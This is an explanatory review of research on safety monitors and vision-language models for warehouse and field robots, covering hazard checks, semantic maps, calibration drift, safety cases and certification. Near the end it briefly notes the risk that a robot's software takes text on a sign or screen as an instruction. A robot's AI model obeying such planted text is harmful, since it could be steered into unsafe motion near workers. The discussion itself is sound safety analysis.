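The researchers tested the hazard check on a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction. They set the thresholds during a run past ladders, paint cans, boxes and other manageable objects, then added cables, caution tape, a mock chemical spill and a person on a ladder. They also asked general-purpose language models directly whether each scene was safe:

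| Method | Hazardous scenes flagged | Safe scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| Asking o3-mini | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini | 100% | 70% |

Ganai and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the two columns, and the Qwen2 version scored highest, at 90%. But it missed 18% of the hazardous scenes, while o4-mini missed none. Asking a language model took about 3 seconds and caused many more false alarms. Voyage AI's embedding model came first on a set of invented boat scenes and OpenAI's on a set of driving scenes, so an engineer couldn't have known beforehand which to use in the construction room.

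In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. A version of AESOP's planner sometimes flew close to people or a fire engine, and a planner that avoided every object often found no path. In a demonstration on the real drone, with external cameras tracking its position, FORTRESS passed over roofs with a fire, parked vehicles and a construction site, and landed on one with a garden. The drone kept 1.5 metres away from hazards, a distance that could close off an entire warehouse aisle.

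### Trials with real robots in 2026

Ho and colleagues ran their gauge monitor on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. If the monitor detected a known failure, the robot recorded the gauge and returned to it later. If the image was unfamiliar because it was blurred, the robot zoomed in and tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the software ran on a remote computer, which is acceptable for reading a gauge but too slow for avoiding an obstacle. In recorded videos, the monitor often produced its result one to three seconds before a person could recognise the outcome, so a version running on the robot might be fast enough for other tasks.

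*Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports inspection patrols by another four-legged robot. The robot detected 95% of blocked fire passages, 90% of occupied lanes, 88% of standing water and 85% of damage to public facilities. The designers had listed these hazards in advance, so the trial measures recognition of known problems. The paper gives an overall miss rate below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates of 95% or less.

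Another approach is to monitor the model that turns images and instructions into movements. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) uses parts of such a model to detect when a robot has strayed from its route. The designers limit the share of normal trips that cause a false alarm. They installed the system on a wheeled AgileX Scout robot, but compared it with simpler rules on a standard navigation benchmark, where those rules missed more than 60% of anomalies.

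*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which used recordings. Three fairly small vision-language models had to label 34,912 images from robots moving around people and obstacles as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The most accurate version was right 73.4% of the time, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No version recognised more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe images, or about 15.

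The task was hard for a VLM. "Unsafe" mostly meant that something was closer than a set distance, between 0.35 and 0.6 metres depending on the robot, which the instructions didn't specify. A laser scanner measures distance directly. The models also had no training for the task, and larger models might do better. The most accurate model recognised about half of the potentially unsafe images when it had laser and motion data and a long series of earlier images.

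Farooq and colleagues also define when a warning is useful. The robot needs time to react, time to brake and a margin:

T = t + v/a + m

where t is the reaction time, v the speed, a the deceleration and m the margin, here in seconds. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a speed of 1.5 m/s, a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 seconds, the warning must come at least 2.25 seconds before the danger. If the monitor requires three alarms in a row at one check a second, the first must come 4.25 seconds before. A warning can also be too early to count, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

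A monitor that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise them in regular use. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes 40 real packing trials with a robot arm, in which the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a needless recovery. With so few trials, the true rate of needless recoveries could still be as high as about 7% per trial. At 7% per trip, a robot that makes 120 trips a shift would make eight or nine needless recoveries in that time.

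### Inputs unlike the calibration data

A monitor's threshold comes from examples of normal operation, but it has to work when conditions are no longer normal. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with simulated driving. They first set the thresholds with normal images from every route. Then they left out all the images from routes where anomalies would later appear, so that the test routes were new to the monitor:

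| Monitor | False alarms, familiar routes | False alarms, new routes |
|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings (CLIP) | 5% | 57% |
| Text embeddings (Mistral) | 5% | 19% |

The CLIP monitor treated an unfamiliar street as an anomaly even when nothing important had changed. At one check a second, a false-alarm rate of 57% would produce more than 20,000 alarms a shift. Mistral held up much better, but its false alarms still almost quadrupled, although Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues write that the text-based monitors don't suffer such drops. They had also corrected the object detector's mistakes before giving Mistral the descriptions. With the uncorrected descriptions, Mistral's accuracy was at best about 70%.

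The mathematical guarantee behind many thresholds has the same weakness. Engineers can limit the false-alarm rate to a chosen value if normal runs during operation are interchangeable with the runs used for calibration. Ward and colleagues list changes that break this condition, including worn hardware, sensor drift and different operators. In a warehouse, new lights or a new brand of packaging could also break it. The old threshold's error rate is then unknown.

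A realistic test leaves out whole aisles, sites or weeks from the calibration data. If engineers choose the test images at random from the same recordings, almost every one will be nearly identical to an image in the calibration set, and the result will look too good.

Recalibrating with recent data helps, but it can also make the software treat a hazard as normal. If a robot drives past a leaking container every day for a week and the software adds those images to its normal data, it stops flagging the leak. Someone has to check the recent data before the software uses it to recalibrate.

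Some robots can do without an unreliable sensor. *PROOF* (2026) describes a walking robot whose software estimates its uncertainty about the ground shown by the depth camera. When the uncertainty is high, the robot stops using the camera and walks without vision. A wheeled vehicle with an unreliable camera might continue slowly using its laser scanner, but only if the scanner can detect the hazards the camera was meant to detect.

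### What a safety case would require

Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, which is the usual way to justify deploying such a system. It is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers define the operating conditions, work out how each learned component could contribute to harm, and derive requirements from that analysis. People independent of the development team test the component with separate data. During operation, the system has to keep checking whether the assumptions still hold and record any violation, because a violation can invalidate the argument.

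For a monitor, this means that a detection rate isn't enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. For a check of scan against map, the specification might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The position estimate is within 10 cm |
| The signal and how often it updates | Average range error, ten times a second |
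| The threshold | Above 0.10 on three scans in a row |
| The response and its deadline | Slow to 0.3 m/s within one second |
| Who resolves the alarm | The shift supervisor |

The designers would then have to show that a range error of 0.10 corresponds to a position error of 10 cm, though the pallet example suggests it may not. They should also monitor gradual changes. Frequent replanning or a rising number of safety stops may mean that conditions are getting worse, even if no single event counts as a failure.

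These monitors fall far short of the reliability expected of safety equipment. In the false-alarm example, two anomalies occur per shift and the monitor misses 5% of them, or one every 100 hours. If every miss were dangerous, that would be 10,000 dangerous failures per million hours, while performance level d allows at most one. The comparison is rough, because performance levels cover only equipment faults and many missed anomalies would be harmless. But the gap is so large that a monitor of this kind can only supplement the protective field, not replace it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise recommends that protection on the robot keep working when central monitoring fails.

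## Does recognising objects help?

Recognising objects can help a robot choose a better route, but the models tested so far are too slow and unreliable to take over the safety stop. Unlike a robot that has only an ordinary occupancy grid, one that recognises objects could ignore pallets when estimating its position, keep further away from people than from boxes, or report why an aisle was blocked.

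A semantic map stores what each object is as well as where its surface is. Rüdt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used a vision-language model (VLM) to build one for a warehouse setting.

### From laser points to named objects

Their robot had two flat laser scanners, which together covered 360 degrees, and a camera facing forwards. The software builds the map in five steps:

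1. Map. SLAM software turns the laser scans into a flat map made of points and estimates where the robot was at each moment.
2. Segment. A program called SAM outlines every separate region in each camera image without naming any of them. The software matches laser points with pixels, so it can place each region on the map.
3. Cluster. The software works out which regions in different images show the same object. It divides the area that two regions share on the map by the total area they cover, and groups them if the result is above 0.3. Two regions of one square metre that overlap by half would just qualify, at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33.
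4. Name. The VLM receives all the views of one object together. Each view combines the whole scene, with the object highlighted in green, and a close-up. The model returns a name, a movability category and a short explanation, or "unknown".
5. Merge. The software copies the name and category to every map point that belongs to the object.

Objects fall into three movability categories. Walls, shelves and charging stations are immovable. Pallets and boxes are movable, because somebody can carry them away. People, robots and anything on wheels are mobile. The category depends on the surroundings as well as the object, so a pallet is movable on the floor but mobile on a pallet jack.

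These categories could help prevent the localisation error caused by the row of pallets. If the software identified that 35 of the robot's 60 laser beams had hit movable objects, it could leave those beams out and estimate the position from the 25 that reached the wall. The categories could also help software sort objects into a map's permanent and temporary layers.

### How well the labels matched

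The test hall contained 18 objects from 13 classes. The software saved a camera image and a laser scan each time the robot moved 30 cm or turned 15 degrees, which produced 74 pairs. The researchers compared the finished map with one they had labelled by hand.

They scored the names by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average of the scores for each class. Suppose 100 map points belong to pallets, and the software labels 95 of them correctly, misses 5, and labels 5 points on a wall as pallets. The score for pallets is then 95/(95 + 5 + 5), or about 90%.

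The measure for movability was mean accuracy, which weights the three categories equally. Suppose the software is right about 98% of 1,000 immovable points, 90% of 100 movable points and 80% of 50 mobile points. It is right about 97% of all points, but its mean accuracy is 89%. The mean is more informative because a wall can contribute far more points than a pallet.

| VLM | Names (mIoU) | Movability (mean accuracy) |
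|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98.93% | 89.17% |
| GPT-o3 | 88.67% | 93.38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.38% | 96.28% |

The model that was best at naming objects was the worst at judging whether they could move. The researchers chose Gemini for the full system after comparing the models on these same 18 objects, so its score of 98.93% is probably slightly inflated. They had also labelled some equipment, such as the charging station, with text the VLM could read.

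With so few objects, one mistake can change a score a lot. If a category contained three objects of equal size and the VLM misjudged one, accuracy for that category would be 67%, and the mean over the three categories would be 89% even if it judged every other object correctly. The 89.17% could therefore reflect only one or two misjudged objects.

The number of views also affected the results. When Gemini received only one view of each object, its naming score fell from 98.93% to 65.90%, although its movability score rose to 94.90%. A robot that has just come round a corner has only one or two views of an unmapped object, so the lower naming score is more relevant to a first encounter.

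In the experiment, the software labelled objects only after the robot had finished driving, so the results don't show whether the labels would have improved the robot's position estimate or route. The VLM also took 5 to 10 seconds per object, long enough for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second to travel 7.5 to 15 metres.

### A robot that walks round a mannequin

A robot at ETH Zurich did act on what a VLM recognised. Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, describe ROAM, a navigation system for a four-legged ANYmal robot. Every 10 seconds it sends camera images to a VLM, which lists what is in view and gives each item a risk between 0 and 1. A faster program then estimates, six times a second, which pixels show which item. The risk of each pixel is

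risk = Σ (risk of the item × probability that the pixel shows it)

Suppose the VLM gives a path a risk of 0.1, grass 0.5 and a lake 1.0. A pixel with a 70% chance of showing path, 20% grass and 10% lake gets a risk of 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.27. The software projects these values onto a terrain map 8 metres square, and the planner avoids high-risk areas.

The team tested ROAM on a 1.2 km campus course against a planner that used only geometry and against ViNT, a trained model that follows a series of stored photographs. Where a mannequin lay on the path, ROAM labelled it a human and went round it, but the geometry-only robot stepped on the mannequin's leg. Further on, a sign warned of road works and directed walkers off the path. ROAM detoured over the grass and returned to the path when another sign allowed it, while the geometry-only robot walked into the construction site.

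The robot completed the course only once with each method, so the result with the signs is a single demonstration. The team repeated the mannequin test separately, with ten trials for each condition:

| Method | Mannequin | Reached the goal | Touched the mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM | Same position each time | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ROAM | Random postures | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10, all slightly |
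| Geometry only | Same position each time | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ViNT | Same position each time | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between 0 and 10 collisions is too large to be chance. But ten trials cannot show that ROAM is safe around people, since a robot that collides in 25% of trials would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision. With random postures, ROAM did touch the mannequin, mostly on thin parts such as the legs.

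The result also applies less directly to wheeled robots in a warehouse. A legged robot can walk over low obstacles, so its software has to distinguish a person lying down from rough ground. A wheeled robot shouldn't drive over either, and its safety scanner would stop it without recognising anything, provided the scan plane crossed the person's body.

The geometry-only robot used a different planner, which may explain part of the difference. Miki and colleagues made a closer comparison by running ROAM's planner with every risk set to zero. In one test the robot took a short cut across grass, and in another it crossed a railway track and reached a dead end. With the risks restored, it kept to the road and stayed off the track.

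Reading signs may be more useful in a warehouse than recognising a mannequin. A robot that can read a "wet floor" sign could avoid a spill that its scanner does not detect.

### The right label in the wrong place

ROAM also completed two hikes in the Swiss Alps, 10.1 km and 2.4 km long, and walked without help about 97% of the time. An operator had to intervene in five situations. One was a turnstile that the robot couldn't fit through. Miki and colleagues attribute the other four mainly to the program that matches items with pixels.

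In one of these cases, a fence blocked the path. The VLM listed the fence and rated it high-risk, but the other program failed to find it in the image, so the risk wasn't marked in the right part of the map and the robot walked into the fence. In another, the program couldn't distinguish a gravel path from the rocks around it, and the robot headed towards a cliff until the operator intervened.

The VLM was an early version of GPT-4 with vision, which is long out of date. A newer model might not have helped much on the hikes, because none of the five interventions resulted mainly from a wrong label. Similarly, a robot could still hit a forklift's raised tine that a VLM has recognised if the software marks the wrong cells.

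VLMs have trouble specifying positions. Researchers outlined the safe areas in 27 images by hand and compared ways of drawing a path to a goal. When the VLM gave the path as pixel coordinates, 67% to 71% of it lay in safe areas, depending on the instructions, compared with 90% for a straight line to the goal. When the VLM only named items and rated their risk, and an ordinary path planner drew the path, 99% of it lay in safe areas.

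Another problem is that new objects can come into view during the 10 seconds between VLM queries. The program gives the highest risk to pixels that match nothing on its current list, which is a sensible default, but it may match a new object with an old item, such as the path the object lies on. The team found that the robot could miss signs between queries, so they added a separate sign detector that makes the robot pause while the VLM reads the sign. The robot also depended on a mobile internet connection, because the VLM ran on a remote server.

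### Noticing that a shelf has moved

Software can keep a map up to date without naming anything in it, as long as it knows where one object ends and the next begins. Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, describe a wheeled robot with a camera on its arm. Its map stores each object separately, together with an estimate of whether the object is still where the map shows it. The estimate is

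α / (α + β)

where α represents evidence that the object is still there and β evidence that it isn't. The real update also weighs how well the shapes match, but a simple count shows the principle. With 8 observations that match the map and 2 that conflict with it, the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. If somebody then moves the object and the next 10 observations all conflict, the estimate falls to 8/20 = 0.4. Once it falls below a threshold, the software treats the object as changed and maps it again.

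An object-level map helps more than an ordinary grid when the robot can see only part of a shelf. If one edge is missing, the software can treat the whole shelf as possibly moved, whereas a grid updates only the cells the sensors cover. The robot also points its arm camera at uncertain areas near its planned path, such as the far side of a blind corner.

In three real scenes with nothing moving, the robot completed all nine laps. It completed six when the camera looked ahead along the path, and three with each of the other three methods. These laps compare ways of pointing the camera and don't show how well the map handles change.

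The evidence about moved objects is thinner. In a simulated corridor, the researchers shifted one row of boxes and later the other, tracking one box in each row. The estimate fell for both tracked boxes, but the drop triggered a new map position for only one. In a real office, they moved a large shelf between four visits, and each time the robot chose a route that suited the shelf's new position. The office test was a single sequence, with no other method for comparison.

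Better coverage also brought more false obstacles. In the scene with L-shaped walls, the final map contained 73% of the real obstacles, compared with 31% when the camera stayed fixed. But 29% of the space it marked as occupied was actually free, compared with 2% for the fixed camera. In a narrow aisle, a false obstacle can send a robot on a detour or stop it.

Qian and colleagues gave every object the same label and assumed that any of them might have moved. The improvements therefore didn't depend on the robot telling a shelf from a box. Separate labels might still let a robot spend less time checking whether walls had moved.

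### Safety margins that depend on the object

A robot that recognises an object can adjust how closely it passes. Keeping a fixed distance, as FORTRESS did from hazards, can make a whole aisle impassable for the robot, so another option is to limit how fast it approaches.

The robot in Qian and colleagues' study follows a rule of this kind. Let h be the distance to an obstacle after subtracting the size of the robot part and a safety margin. The robot may approach no faster than

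v = γ · h

where γ sets how cautious it is. The researchers used γ = 0.7 per second, a radius of 0.25 metres for parts of the arm and a margin of 0.15 metres. If the centre of such a part is 1.4 metres from an obstacle, h is 1 metre and the part may approach at up to 0.7 metres per second. At half that clearance, the limit is 0.35.

They used the same γ for every object. A semantic version could use 0.7 for a rack and 0.3 for a person, so the robot would approach the person at no more than 0.3 metres per second from the same distance. If the software mistook the person for a rack, the robot would go faster than it should but would still slow down as it got closer. The same mistake would do far more harm in a system that ignored racks altogether.

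### Sharing one robot's view with the fleet

When clutter partly blocks an aisle, each robot may find a way round, but the fleet software keeps sending more robots there because it has no record of the clutter. In *Industrial ReMEmbR*, Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues (2026) propose a shared memory to keep such a record. They work at Idealworks and NVIDIA and were testing their own system.

Each robot turns a three-second video clip into a vector of 768 numbers and sends the vector, the time and its position to a server. The server also stores one vector for phrases describing an occupied aisle and another for phrases describing a clear one, and it labels the aisle by whichever is more similar to the clip's vector. A vision-language model describes the scene in words only if somebody asks, which saves a lot of computing.

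The team compared this method with two that had a VLM examine every image. The test used 914 images from a simulated warehouse, 607 with traffic ahead and 307 without:

| Method | Occupied aisles recognised | Clear aisles recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare vectors | 73.8% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| VLM lists obstacles | 88.4% | 42.3% | 65.3% |
| VLM describes the scene | 27.1% | 91.1% | 59.1% |

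Guessing would score 50% on average, so 71.3% is a modest result. The method would be less useful on a quiet site. If 10 of 100 aisles were occupied, the best method would correctly flag about 7 of them as occupied, but would also flag about 28 of the 90 clear ones. About one warning in five would be right, so fleet software that acted on every warning would cause many unnecessary detours.

The test also didn't cover aisles blocked by pallets or piles of boxes, the problem that motivated the system. An aisle counted as occupied only if the simulator had placed another vehicle or agent ahead of the robot. Yammine and colleagues did not test whether the map improved the fleet's routes either.

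The robot's computer took almost 12 seconds to produce the vector, and the map checks for new information every 10 seconds. That may be fast enough to divert robots still several aisles away, but it's much too slow for braking. For privacy, the software can also blank out people in its images, so a memory built this way would be a poor guide to where people are working.

Signs and other text can also mislead a system that reads them. Yammine and colleagues warn that the software could take a sign or screen in the camera's view as an instruction, and say they are working on protection against this. The same risk applies to a robot like ROAM, which left the path because of an instruction on a sign.

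### Warnings that come too early

The three small VLMs tested by Farooq and colleagues almost never recognised an image of an unsafe situation, but they often gave some warning beforehand. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. The researchers counted the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and considered it useful if it left enough time to brake but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary.

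| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with laser and motion data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

No version tested for timing gave more than 19 useful warnings. InternVL with six images missed only two events, but it classified just 54% of all images correctly, fewer than a program that labelled every image "safe". A model that often labels images "potentially unsafe" will give some kind of warning before almost any event, but a robot that slowed down for every warning would lose a lot of time.

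With long series of images and no laser data, the InternVL model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A robot that acted only on its most confident answers would have kept many of the mistakes and discarded many of the correct answers. Qwen's confidence was more useful because it was usually higher for correct answers.

Farooq and colleagues argue that an early warning is more useful than recognising danger once it has arrived, which is reasonable for a robot that needs time to brake. Their results show that timing is a separate problem from classifying images, since Qwen was the best at classification but InternVL gave the most useful warnings. The robots in the recordings couldn't respond to the warnings, so the study doesn't show whether any warning would have prevented a collision.

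### Should recognition decide when a robot stops?

Michael Bearman argues in his July 2026 EHS Today commentary that AI can make a warehouse more productive but should never be responsible for its safety. On this view, AI may steer the robot, but a separate system has to protect people. Farooq and colleagues see a larger role for AI, suggesting that a vision-language model's answer, its confidence and the time remaining could help determine whether a robot carries on, slows down or stops.

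A further step would be to certify a system that recognises people. Supporters could argue that this would let robots use smaller protective fields and stop less often for harmless objects.

The argument about smaller fields is weak where a person is in the robot's path, because the robot needs the same distance to stop whether or not it recognises what is ahead. Recognition can even lengthen the field. At 1.5 metres per second, an extra 0.3 seconds of processing would extend the 1.7-metre field calculated earlier by 45 cm, to 2.15 metres.

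Recognition could help more at the sides, where a turning robot's detection field can swing into a rack. If the software could reliably identify the rack, the robot could ignore it and keep going. But it would still have to detect a person standing in front of the rack.

Avoiding needless stops is useful, but the software has to be able to cancel a stop, and a mistake could then injure somebody. Suppose a person enters a vehicle's field once an hour. To meet performance level d, the software could mistake a person for something harmless at most once in a million encounters. Engineers would need about three million encounters without a mistake to show this with 95% confidence. At a site with 2,000 encounters a day, that would take about four years, and they might have to start again for a new version of the software.

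Certifying the equipment wouldn't guarantee that the robot recognises people, because a camera can work perfectly while its software fails to recognise a kneeling worker. Adding a second camera may not help much if both use the same model and it makes the same mistake with both.

A complete ban on AI in safety functions also has drawbacks. A camera that recognised people might have kept the vehicle in the Washington State accident stopped. The ILIAD team could test its speed limits near people only in simulation, because the speed-limit layer had no safety certification.

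Bearman's rule and these examples are compatible if AI can add a stop or lower the speed but can never cancel a stop. If the software misses a person, the laser scanner still provides the same protection as before, as long as the site keeps its original fields and speeds. If managers shorten the fields because the camera seems reliable, safety will depend on the AI.

As of 2026, the ratings of SICK's 3D safety camera and Sonair's ultrasonic sensor cover detecting that something is present, but not telling a person from a pallet.

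Standards and laws still lag behind the technology. The technical content of R15.08 Part 1 dates from 2020 and predates all the VLMs in these studies. In Europe, the safeguards for AI safety functions due by August 2028 could change the rules for person-recognition systems that manufacturers are designing now.

A site can avoid some needless stops without waiting for those rules. If the software recognises a pallet from 10 metres away, the planner can choose another aisle before the pallet enters the protective field. If the software misidentifies an object, the robot may take an unnecessary detour or wait for something that won't move, but the error doesn't affect its safety scanner.
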